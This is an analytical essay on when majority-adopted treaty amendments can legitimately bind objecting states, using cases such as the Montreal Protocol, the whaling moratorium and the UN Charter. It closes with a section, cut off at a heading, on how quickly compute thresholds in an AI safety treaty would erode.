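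The disagreement is largely about whether judges should examine international delegations more strictly than domestic ones. When Congress delegates power to a federal agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is very lenient. The Supreme Court last struck down statutes for failing it in 1935, and in June 2025 it again declined to tighten the test when it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that international delegations should face the same test. But it accepts that a court could reasonably find no intelligible principle if a treaty allows amendment without unanimous consent and nothing limits that power.

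That concession matters for the design of amendment rules. A power to tighten timetables for listed chemicals after a scientific assessment looks much like the powers Congress gives agencies every year, but a power to amend any part of a treaty by a two-thirds vote does not.

McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, worries more about accountability, and would require the US to make such delegations by treaty, so that two thirds of the Senate consent in advance. Others have come to think that the constitutional problem is usually manageable. According to Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, Bradley found that the difficulties usually fade once one considers the legislation, court rulings and practice surrounding a treaty. For example, Congress addressed the concern that foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention might violate the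 constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by requiring a warrant from an American judicial official whenever the owner of a private site refuses consent. Julian Ku, who had called for stricter review, wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) that he and Bradley had come to agree that courts can deal with most international delegations, though not all, by refusing to treat them as domestic law without legislation.

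This answer protects Congress but weakens the treaty somewhat. If each change needs a new statute, it can wait in Congress as long as amendments to the 1960 shipping convention waited in parliaments. Unlike those amendments, the change already binds the US internationally, so the delay can put the country in breach.

### How far a treaty can develop without the German parliament

Germany's Basic Law requires the legislature to approve important treaties by statute. The Federal Constitutional Court has had to decide how much a treaty can change before the government needs another statute.

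In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept that provided for military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member, which the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention. The PDS, a left-wing party in the German Bundestag, argued that the government had helped to rewrite the treaty without parliament's consent. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the claim in November 2001. It held that the statute approving the treaty had approved a programme of cooperation, and that the government could help develop the treaty within that programme but not beyond it. The government had stayed within its authority because the Concept did not formally amend the treaty and NATO still served to keep the peace. This test leaves ministers a lot of room. The judges had split four to four in 1994 on a similar complaint about the use of German forces abroad.

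In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Court was stricter about counting a parliament's silence as consent. The treaty allows EU leaders to replace unanimity with majority voting in some areas if they all agree and no national parliament objects within six months. The Court held that the right to object was no substitute for ratification. Under the general version of this clause, Germany's representative may agree only after both houses of the German legislature pass a law. The legislature wrote this requirement into statute the same year.

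A country can refuse to treat its silence as consent under domestic law, even if a treaty treats it that way internationally. But this works in the EU only because every leader must agree to the change, so Germany can block it. If a majority could make the change without Germany, the lack of a German law approving it would not stop it, and Germany would face the same choice as any other objecting state.

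### Did the treaty body have the power?

A decision is *ultra vires* if it goes beyond the powers states gave the international body that made it, as Bradley and Kelley note. An outvoted state can raise this objection even after accepting that majorities may bind it, because it agreed only to decisions within those powers.

Liberia and Panama won on this ground in 1960, against the organisation that is now the IMO. Its founding convention reserved at least eight seats on the Maritime Safety Committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage, but the other members left both off the committee in 1959, arguing that the ships really belonged to foreigners. The International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to five that this broke the convention. In 1961 the members elected a new committee that included both countries, but they also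 confirmed everything the old committee had done.

In 1962 the Court, again by nine to five, rejected French and Soviet objections to paying for UN peacekeeping. The Soviet Union had refused to help pay for the forces in the Middle East and the Congo, partly on the ground that only the Security Council could authorise them. France had paid its share for the Middle East but not for the Congo. The Court presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it was appropriate for one of the organisation's stated purposes. It also observed that each UN organ must, at least initially, judge its own jurisdiction. Both countries still refused to pay. During the General Assembly's 1964–65 session their arrears reached two years' contributions, the point at which a member can lose its vote there under the Charter. The Assembly held almost the whole session without formal votes to avoid a confrontation.

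National courts sometimes decide for themselves whether an international body has exceeded its powers. In 2020 the German Constitutional Court held that the European Central Bank had done so in a bond-buying programme, because it had not shown that the programme was proportionate. The court also held that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving the programme. The bank supplied further documents, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied. The European Commission opened a case against Germany over the ruling and dropped it in December 2021, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence. If several national courts claimed this power over the same treaty, its rules could differ from country to country.

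Most complaints of this kind get no ruling, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. No court has decided whether the whaling moratorium lacked the scientific basis that the convention requires, or whether MARPOL's annex on air pollution can cover a compulsory payment.

### When does an adjustment become a new obligation?

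Objecting states can also claim that the majority used an easy procedure for a change that needed a harder one. The Montreal Protocol's easier procedure, adjustment, requires no ratification, yet the parties have used it to tighten obligations substantially. In 1992 they added methyl bromide to the protocol by amendment and agreed only to freeze its production and consumption at 1991 levels. They then used adjustments to agree in 1995 to phase it out in developed countries by 2010, and in 1997 to bring that date forward to 2005. Developed countries that had ratified only a freeze were therefore bound by a ban.

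The best reply is in the text of Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, which allows further "reductions" in the substances already controlled and lets the parties decide their scope, amount and timing. Nothing in the article prevents the parties from reducing a substance to zero, and a state that ratified the 1992 amendment could have read the article before ratifying.

A majority may try to avoid the amendment rules by calling a change an interpretation. Binder explains in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that courts can read general terms in light of new circumstances but may not revise the treaty. The parties' own later practice can take a treaty further from its original meaning, but only if it involves all of them. The International Court of Justice applied this limit in the 2014 whaling case. Australia relied on resolutions that the Whaling Commission had passed without Japan's support,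 and the Court refused to treat them as an agreed interpretation of the convention.

### When a change transforms the bargain

Some states might accept that a majority followed the correct procedure but still claim that the treaty is no longer the one they joined. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

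The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. In 1973 it rejected Iceland's argument that new fishing techniques had ended its agreement with the United Kingdom to accept the Court's jurisdiction. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The Court replied that these changes were not closely enough connected to the purpose of the treaty, and that Article 62 should apply only in exceptional cases. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, to negotiate, and did not itself rewrite the treaty for the new circumstances. As Binder notes, more than 25 years later the two states had still not found a solution.

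An outvoted state would find Article 62 even harder to use. It accepted the clause that allowed the amendment, so the other parties can argue that everyone foresaw amendments, even if nobody knew their content. The state would have to show that no party could have expected an amendment of that kind, which comes close to claiming that the majority exceeded its powers.

In 1997 the U.S. Senate tried to strengthen its position in advance by declaring that the collapse of the Australia Group, an informal forum of states that coordinate export controls on chemicals, would be a "fundamental change in circumstances" for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The president must certify every year that the Group remains effective, or else seek the Senate's support for staying in the treaty. The declaration is useful as a political warning, but the other parties never agreed to it, and naming the event in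 advance makes it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw it.

### Can an outvoted state leave if the treaty is silent?

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that a party may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The UN Charter and the WHO Constitution have no such clause, and both let a majority bind all members to an amendment, so a state could in principle be trapped under an amendment it rejects.

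The San Francisco conference dealt with this problem in 1945 in a statement outside the Charter. The delegates did not want to advertise an exit, because members had weakened the League of Nations by leaving it. They said that a member's highest duty was to continue cooperating, but that the UN would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw. They also said that a member could leave if an amendment changed its rights and obligations in a way it could not accept, or if an amendment won the necessary vote but then failed for lack of ratifications. States could therefore leave if a permanent member blocked a reform that most governments wanted.

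The statement has no treaty force, but it is strong evidence of what the founders intended, and under Article 56 such an intention is enough to rebut the presumption. Its weakness is that the state itself judges whether it can accept the amendment. No member has relied on the statement to leave over an amendment. Indonesia announced its departure in January 1965, in protest at Malaysia's election to the Security Council, and came back the following year. The UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation and did not ask it to apply again. When the Soviet Union and several allies walked out of the WHO in 1949 and 1950, the WHO similarly listed them as inactive members until they returned.

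Without such evidence, a treaty with no withdrawal clause can be very hard to leave. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed. The committee that monitors the covenant added that the drafters had deliberately left out a right of withdrawal, and North Korea remains a party.

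It is therefore unsettled whether an outvoted state has a right to leave when neither a treaty clause nor a founding statement grants one. Supporters of such a right can argue that states would not have accepted majority amendment without it. But the drafters of the Rome Statute and the IAEA Statute wrote the right to leave into the text, which suggests that they did not take it for granted.

### Ninety days and a parliamentary calendar

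A short deadline for objections can leave a legislature out, even when nobody disputes the majority's powers. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 90 days to object to a recommended change to the annexes. The US Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, more than four years after the US signed it in January 1993. In the UK, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and with a long recess this can take up most of the 90 days. The short deadlines give ministers more influence over treaty changes than parliaments have. Binder describes a similar shift in the climate regime, where government representatives settle many details at annual conferences, generally without parliamentary approval.

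Many legislatures deal with this by authorising changes in advance. The US Clean Air Act covers future adjustments to the Montreal Protocol and requires the EPA to speed up a domestic phase-out if the parties tighten the international one. For methyl bromide, however, Congress chose a fixed reference. In 1998 it told the EPA to adopt a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's as of 21 October that year. A fixed reference lets legislators know what they are approving, but domestic law falls behind whenever the treaty changes.

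Other countries use both methods. British ministers can write shipping regulations that refer to an IMO instrument as amended from time to time, so that later changes apply automatically. German statutes approving shipping treaties often let a ministry bring amendments into force by regulation, but the Basic Law requires the statute to define the content, purpose and extent of that power. Under Dutch law, amendments to an approved treaty's annexes generally do not need parliamentary approval if they only implement the main text.

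Congress keeps tighter control over amendments to the IMF's Articles. Under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945, no American official may accept one unless Congress authorises it by law, which allowed Congress to hold up the IMF's 2010 reforms.

Reporting duties are weaker but easier to combine with short deadlines. If ministers must tell parliament about a proposal before voting on it, legislators can still influence the country's position or demand an objection in time. A report after the objection period ends is of little use to them. Under an opt-out rule, but not a binding majority rule, a government can also object as a precaution and withdraw the objection once parliament agrees, as the International Health Regulations allow.

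Provisional application lets willing states apply a change before it enters into force. In 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted an amendment setting new emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed 144 acceptances and entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. States that had chosen to apply it provisionally, or to meet their targets anyway, did not have to wait until then.

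Provisional application can bypass a parliament more thoroughly than tacit acceptance does. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, and applied it provisionally for 15 years, although its parliament never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion under that treaty. Russia argued that its constitution required parliament's consent before it could be bound to arbitrate such a dispute. A Dutch court accepted a version of this argument in 2016, but higher courts rejected it, and Russia lost its last appeal in the Netherlands in October 2025.

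## Does consent given in advance make later changes legitimate?

An amendment can follow a treaty's rules exactly and still seem unjust to a state that voted against it. Its supporters usually reply that the state agreed to those rules when it joined. This is the prior consent argument:

1. The state joined the treaty voluntarily.
2. The treaty told it that a majority could later change its obligations, and roughly how far.
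3. If it disliked a change, it could afford to leave.
4. The government that joined had the authority to commit later governments.
5. A state that accepts a procedure on these terms also accepts what the procedure produces.

Conclusion: an amendment that results from the procedure binds the state legitimately, even if it voted no.

If one premise is false, the amendment may still be lawful, but the state's earlier consent no longer explains why it ought to accept the result.

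"Legitimate" has two meanings here. In the moral sense, a rule is legitimate if the body that made it had the right to do so, which gives states a reason to comply even with rules they dislike. In the descriptive sense, a rule is legitimate if governments accept that body's authority and are willing to comply for that reason. Compliance alone doesn't show that a rule is legitimate in either sense, because governments may also obey rules out of fear of sanctions or break them when nobody is watching. The prior consent argument is about the moral sense.

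### Was joining voluntary?

The French international lawyer Alain Pellet distinguishes consent from will. A state wills a treaty if it wants it, but it can consent out of resignation or even dismay, and international law requires only consent. In *Consenting Is Not Willing*, Pellet calls it "pure hypocrisy" to assume that a state's will is free whenever it has followed the usual procedure for concluding a treaty. A small state's consent is as valid as a large state's, even though the small state has less freedom to refuse.

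Courts have been reluctant to question whether a party that signed an agreement did so freely. In Iceland's fisheries dispute with the United Kingdom and West Germany, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that unequal power alone did not void the agreements. In 2019 it found that Mauritius's agreement to give up the Chagos Islands, made shortly before independence from Britain, had not freely expressed the people's will. But the Court avoided calling this coercion under treaty law and relied instead on the colony's right to keep its territory whole.

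The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a harder case. Developing countries had long resisted stronger international rules on patents and copyright, but they accepted the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property in the 1990s because WTO membership required it. Guzman (2012), in *The Case Against Consent in International Law*, offers two interpretations. Either these countries accepted stricter patent rules in exchange for better access to foreign markets, or they had no real choice, because the WTO was replacing the old trading system and they could not stay under the old one. On the second interpretation, their consent does not show that the agreement left them better off than before.

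The legal scholar Joseph Weiler compared most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on a software licence. He wrote, "One cannot afford to be out, and one cannot afford to leave." *Comment on Nico Krisch*, by Benvenisti and Downs, quotes the passage with approval.

The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argues in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011) that actual consent can make much of international law legitimate. Few people agree to be governed by the country they are born in, so consent is a poor foundation for domestic law. States, however, do sign and ratify treaties, and they depend on one another less than the citizens of one country do. Lister makes an exception for a narrow set of basic prohibitions, which need no state's agreement.

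His defence works best for treaties that a state can do without. The United States, China and India, for example, have stayed out of the International Criminal Court and still trade with its members. It works less well if other states have made staying out damaging, because a state that will lose its existing markets unless it signs has much less choice than one that would only forgo a new benefit.

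### Could the state foresee the change?

A state can consent to a decision before knowing what it will be, a kind of consent Pellet calls a "one-way ticket". A 1966 agreement gave the UN Secretary-General the power to choose how Guyana and Venezuela would settle a territorial dispute, from a list of methods in the UN Charter. In 2018 he chose the International Court of Justice. Venezuela objected, but in 2020 the Court held that Venezuela had already consented, because the Secretary-General's choice would have no effect if the parties had to agree to it again.

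Venezuela could at least read the list, which included going to court, but a general power to amend a treaty has no such list. Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer, argued in 1993 that accepting majority voting does not mean accepting the substance of every later amendment, and he called states' supposed consent "a pure legal fiction". Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, quotes him and also rejects the prior consent argument, partly because few treaties set out their future direction clearly enough for a state to accept it by joining.

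This is mainly an objection to the fifth premise. A person who agrees to let a committee set the membership fee has not agreed to every rule the committee might make. In 1999, Daniel Bodansky, an American scholar of environmental law, drew a related distinction between a state's specific consent to an obligation and its general consent to a system that will create obligations. He expected environmental treaties to face more challenges to their legitimacy as they relied more on general consent.

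Many of these treaties begin with modest duties and add stricter ones as the science improves, a process the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée examined in *COPing with Consent* (2002). A modest start attracts more members because they give up little. Vague terms also make joining easier, but they make it harder to say what a state agreed to. Most of these treaties avoid the problem by requiring states to consent again later. Helfer notes that they usually require ratification by states when a majority can adopt an amendment, and consensus for adoption when silence counts as acceptance.

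How foreseeable a change is depends on the clause. Parties to the Montreal Protocol knew that a majority might cut a listed chemical to zero. The whaling convention was less clear because its preamble referred to the orderly development of the whaling industry. A government that joined in 1946 could expect lower quotas, but had less reason to expect a worldwide ban on commercial whaling.

### Could the state afford to leave?

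A government with a clear legal right to withdraw from a treaty may still decide that leaving would do it too much harm. Helfer says it could lose the benefits of membership, face pressure from stronger states and damage its reputation. He finds it hard to imagine a state leaving the WTO because it had lost a case there.

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 a year to a state, and an amendment reduces that value by 60. The state stays because it still gains 40. It would also have stayed if the majority had reduced the value by 99. Its decision therefore shows only that it would lose less from the amendment than from leaving. The more valuable the treaty, the more a majority can take from a member before it leaves, and the less its continued membership shows about whether it consents.

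Japan could leave the whaling convention because it no longer gained much from membership. A state that depends on a treaty for trade or money is more likely to stay and break the new rule. In the early 1990s, for example, several former Soviet countries could not cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals as fast as the Montreal Protocol required. They remained parties and missed the limits, and later received international funding to help them comply. Helfer expects that a state that decides to avoid a rule it did not accept will usually breach it. Renegotiation requires the majority to change its mind, while a quiet breach may have no consequences for the state.

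### Can one government commit the next?

After losing the First World War, Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, which opened the Kiel Canal to foreign ships. In 1921 it refused passage to the *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions to Poland. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled against Germany. Pellet thinks the case shows that consent explains how a state takes on an obligation but not why the state remains bound once it no longer agrees.

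One practical reason to let governments bind their successors is that nobody could make a long-term agreement with a country if every election released it from its treaties. Governments also borrow money that later ones must repay. But lenders cannot vote to increase the debt, whereas a majority of a treaty's parties may be able to increase a later government's obligations. A new parliament cannot amend a treaty by itself, though it can repeal an ordinary law.

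Who gave the original consent also matters. Guzman notes that if a government does not represent its people, its agreement to a rule does not necessarily mean that the rule is good for them. International law generally treats a dictatorship's ratification like a democracy's. That makes treaties more reliable, but it weakens the moral argument that a dictatorship's people accepted the rule.

Meyer (2014) argues in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* that a government might still want to commit its successors because standing treaty bodies guarantee members a seat in later negotiations. A declining power keeps its voice after others have overtaken it, while a rising power gains influence now and insurance in case its growth stops. Later governments inherit a vote as well as obligations. This is a good answer to the complaint that earlier governments bind later ones, provided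 that the vote has some influence, which it may not for a small state that is nearly always in the minority.

### How much is consent worth?

Guzman asks what would be lost without consent, and concludes that international lawyers overrate it. He does not try to show that an outvoted state consented after all. Agreement by every affected state is the best available evidence that a rule benefits them all, but requiring it also blocks rules that would benefit most of them a great deal.

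Guzman gives the example of a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose cleaner factories would cost the polluter 40 and benefit it by 10, while the neighbour would gain 60. Together the two countries would gain 30, but the polluter would lose 30, so it refuses. Economists would call this change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners would gain more than the losers would lose. If governments judge their own interests correctly, a consent requirement permits only Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off.

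The neighbour can solve the problem by paying. If it gives the polluter 35, the polluter gains 5 and the neighbour gains 25, so both agree. This is harder with 190 countries, because each can hold out for a larger payment and hope that the others will pay. A holdout can also weaken a rule it never intends to accept. Meyer describes how negotiators weakened the International Criminal Court's rules on aggression in 2010 to satisfy states that were unlikely to ratify them.

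A comparison with domestic politics also counts against a strict consent requirement. As Guzman points out, most people would think it undemocratic to let any small group block a law. Similarly, an old treaty rule that most states now reject can lose legitimacy because a minority refuses to change it. However, Guzman mainly wants governments to give more weight to the non-binding standards and opinions of international bodies, rather than to let majorities rewrite treaties.

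Adding up gains doesn't show who loses. Without the payment of 35, the polluter in the example loses 30, and it might be the poorer of the two countries. Within a country, taxes and public spending can offset some of these losses, and a group that loses one vote may win the next. Most treaties have nothing comparable, so the same state may lose repeatedly without compensation.

Samantha Besson, a Swiss legal scholar, argued in 2016 that the consent of democratic states matters because it respects reasonable disagreement among states about what international law should contain. In a line that Pellet quotes, she describes consent as "an agreement to disagree further". On her view, a majority that overrides a democracy also overrides the result of that country's own public debate, even if the majority is right.

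### What replaces consent in practice?

Some scholars expected governments to turn to majority voting as they faced more problems that no country could solve alone. These problems often involve global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and it can do so if new rules bind only the states that consent to them.

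*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, and did not find that shift. Treaties mostly still required consent, but governments increasingly bypassed them through informal bodies and unilateral action, which gave powerful states more control. For example, the Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members but sets anti-money-laundering standards for the whole world. Countries outside it generally follow them because foreign banks can become wary of countries on its high-risk list.

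Powerful states have also bypassed a binding majority rule. In December 1971 ten rich countries met in Washington and changed the world's exchange rates without involving most IMF members. Pellet notes that their informal agreement did not meet the requirements for amending the IMF's Articles.

Benvenisti and Downs doubt that formal consent ever restrained powerful states much. They also see some benefit in its decline, because open domination is harder to deny than domination behind a formally equal treaty, and it provokes demands to be heard and given reasons. *From Contract to Status*, another reply to Krisch, also argues that the old consent-based system hid power behind formal equality.

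Majority voting looks better when compared with what Krisch found than with an ideal of free consent. An outvoted state at least took part in the debate and the vote, while a state that follows an informal club's rules may have had no chance to do either. This is a reason to prefer voting to domination, but it doesn't prove that the outvoted state agreed.

### Other standards of legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane kept a place for consent but did not rely on it alone. They required the ongoing consent of democratic states, along with three further conditions:

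- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious human rights abuses.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must do better than the feasible alternatives.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct must broadly match its stated purposes and procedures.

Outsiders can seldom check these conditions on their own, so the institution must also publish reliable information and let critics challenge its goals as well as its decisions.

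Under this standard, a signature from 1990 is not enough to make later amendments legitimate, because democracies must give the institution their ongoing support. A democracy can lose one vote and still support the institution, so the standard allows an occasional defeat. But a treaty body has reason to worry if the same democracies lose again and again.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks states should represent their peoples and associate on fair terms when they form agreements. He gives state consent a large role because he considers a world parliament unrealistic for now, but he thinks consent loses much of its value if one side can dictate terms. He also thinks that when a goal is morally mandatory, such as avoiding a climate disaster, a state may reject an agreement only if it gives the others a reasonable explanation, for example that its share of the burden is unfair.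 The South Pacific fisheries commission similarly accepts objections only on limited grounds and sends them to reviewers.

In 2015 the German legal scholar Isabelle Ley used parliamentary opposition as a model to argue that a legitimate system must let states propose real alternatives and let later majorities reverse earlier decisions. By that standard, high voting thresholds have a weakness. If a rule takes three quarters of the votes to adopt and three quarters to repeal, just over a quarter can keep it in place against everyone else. In 2006 a narrow majority of the whaling commission declared the moratorium unnecessary, but the ban remained because lifting it required three quarters of the votes.

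Ley's standard has a drawback too. If a simple majority could repeal any rule, companies and governments would hesitate to spend money complying with it. Reversal also comes too late for some kinds of harm, since a later vote to restore a fishing quota cannot bring back an extinct stock.

### Unequal power

An amendment rule might be unfair because of how it distributes votes, even if a state joined freely, understood the rule and could leave without serious hardship.

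Giving each state one vote ignores population. The 129 least populous UN members hold two thirds of the seats in the General Assembly but have only about a tenth of the world's people. Together, they could adopt an amendment to the Charter over the objections of governments that represent the other nine tenths. Voting by population would also have problems, because India and China together would have more than a third of the votes, and some governments would vote on behalf of their people without ever having won a free election.

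Weighted votes usually reflect money. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people but less than 3 percent of the votes at the IMF, while the United States has about 4 percent of the people and 16 percent of the votes. Those who lend the money understandably want to control how the Fund uses it. But they also have a large say in any change to the voting rules, so they can keep their votes long after their share of the world economy has shrunk.

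A veto held by a few states protects them from rules that bind everyone else. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In 2004 the Council required all UN members to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, but it did not limit the five's own arsenals. Any of these five states, which were the most able to cause harm, could have vetoed such a limit.

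The Council had already gone further than most treaty bodies in September 2001, less than three weeks after the terrorist attacks on the United States. As Helfer recounts, it made the main provisions of a convention on terrorist financing binding on all 191 UN members, although only four states had ratified the convention. All fifteen Council members voted in favour. The other 176 states had no vote, though they had accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN. This case is harder to justify by prior consent than an ordinary amendment is, because an outvoted treaty party at least had a vote. Few governments objected, probably because most wanted to stop terrorist financing anyway.

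The usual defence of vetoes is that the most powerful states would otherwise stay out. This may be correct, and a treaty without the most dangerous states might achieve little. But this defence justifies the veto by its results, and does not show that the other states were treated fairly or chose the arrangement freely. At San Francisco in 1945, smaller states disliked the Security Council's design but won only minor concessions, because they valued UN membership too much to refuse.

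A double majority does not protect a country whose interests differ from those of its own group. No voting rule can prevent threats made outside the meeting room either, as the shipping dispute showed.

### Will an outvoted state comply?

Evidence about moral legitimacy includes how states joined, how they share votes and costs, and whether they can reverse a decision. Objections, breaches and unpaid dues are better evidence of what governments are willing to accept, but even these are ambiguous. For example, Japan withdrew its objection to the whaling moratorium under an American threat, so we can infer little from the withdrawal about whether Japan thought the ban legitimate.

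Pellet expects a state to comply more readily with a rule it has accepted. That is plausible, but a state can consent to a treaty and still comply with it very poorly. Human rights treaties bind only the states that join them, and the figures Helfer collected show large differences in compliance. European states regularly carried out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, though sometimes late. In the Americas, a 2003 report found full compliance in 8 percent of disputes and partial compliance in 47 percent. A 1995 report on the UN Human Rights Committee found that states had carried out its non-binding decisions, or said they would, in about 30 percent of cases. These bodies differ in their powers and members, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of consent.

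Guzman adds that high compliance does not always mean a treaty is valuable. Everyone would obey a treaty that required people to breathe, without changing their behavior. States often break the ban on war crimes, but the ban is still valuable if it prevents some of those crimes. By the same reasoning, a majority's rule might be worth having even if the outvoted states only partly comply.

Helfer argues that compliance depends heavily on what a state gains by breaking the rule. The table gives a simple example of two kinds of problem. Higher numbers are better for the state.

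| What happens | Payoff if states mainly need assurance | Payoff if states are tempted to free-ride |
|---|---|---|
| The state and the others comply | 4 | 3 |
| The state breaks the rule, the others comply | 3 | 4 |
| The state complies, the others break the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone breaks the rule | 2 | 1 |

In some problems, each state does best by complying as long as the others do, so states mainly need assurance that the others will comply. Helfer puts much of the fight against terrorism in this group, because a country with lax controls can endanger itself and all the others. A rule that binds every state can help here even if some haven't consented, because it gives each government more reason to expect the others to act.

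When states are tempted to free-ride, each does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone complied. Helfer places global environmental protection in this group. A vote does not remove the temptation, so the treaty has to make compliance worthwhile in other ways. The Montreal Protocol gave even reluctant governments a reason to comply by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out and by setting up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. But its parties have made every adjustment by consensus, so its good record does not show how a government would respond after losing a vote.

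## Why might an AI safety treaty need to bind objecting states?

Two main arguments support letting an AI safety treaty bind states that object. First, AI improves so quickly that a limit on training could be out of date before governments ratified a new one. Second, a single state that opted out of the limit might build the system that the others had agreed not to build. The speed of progress is a good reason to count silence as acceptance, but a weaker reason to override an objection. The danger from a single holdout better justifies overriding objections, though only for certain obligations.

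### Why a fixed compute threshold gets weaker

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most regulate training above a compute threshold. Compute is convenient to limit because large-scale training needs specialised chips from a few suppliers, and developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. But governments mainly care about what the finished system can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that.

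Developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute by improving their algorithms and training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined scores from 38 tests into a single measure of capability. They related it to training compute like this:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

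Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. If *b* rises while the compute limit stays the same, the limit allows more capable models.

Ho and colleagues estimate that *b* rises by about 0.3 units a year. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At that rate, a treaty that froze training compute at GPT-4's level would allow a model as capable as GPT-5 after about three and a half years. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so reaching GPT-5's level could take anywhere from about two to ten years.

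### How far the threshold must fall

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of *g* each year. If an amendment takes *t* years, the threshold must fall by a factor of *g*ᵗ to hold capability constant. In the model above, *g* = exp(Δ*b*/*k*), where Δ*b* is the yearly rise in *b*. The central values are Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, so *g* is about 6.

| Time the amendment takes | Example | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 20 |
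|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | An emergency change | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 270 days | A change to the chemical weapons annexes, from the Executive Council's recommendation, if no party objects | 2.3 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 18 months | A technical amendment to SOLAS, from adoption, at the earliest | 5.2 | 14.7 | 89 |

Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* = 6 each year. If an amendment takes 18 months to take effect, the threshold must by then be about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to allow only the capability it allowed on the day of the vote. Delegates can vote for that lower number in advance, but they have to guess *g*, and developers may still train up to the old limit until the amendment takes effect.

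A later amendment may not undo what objecting states build in the meantime. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and run the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that governments could not feasibly stop people from using such models. Under their treaty, governments would try only to limit further training.

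### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of *g* vary a lot. A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 put it at about 3, but counted only the initial phase of training, in which a model learns from large general datasets. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives its author's best guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

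| Estimate | Central value of *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, from the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, from the models with the best algorithms and data | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80 percent interval) |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 (80 percent interval) |

At the low end of these ranges, amending a treaty every few years could be enough, but at the high end even a nine-month amendment procedure would leave the threshold far too loose.

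Much of this spread comes from the data. Ho and colleagues had to estimate *k* from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply values of 5 and 4 for *g*, while the third implies 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

MIRI measured how quickly later developers matched a capability others had already reached, and the data alone gave estimates between 16 and 60, depending on the method. The full post compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one performed better with about a tenth of the compute.

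This catch-up rate is probably the more relevant one for a treaty, because governments would want to know how soon other developers could reach a capability they already considered dangerous. But it may overstate how much algorithms have improved, because small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones and developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests. According to the post, a few unusual models can also shift the result considerably.

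### A treaty would change the rate

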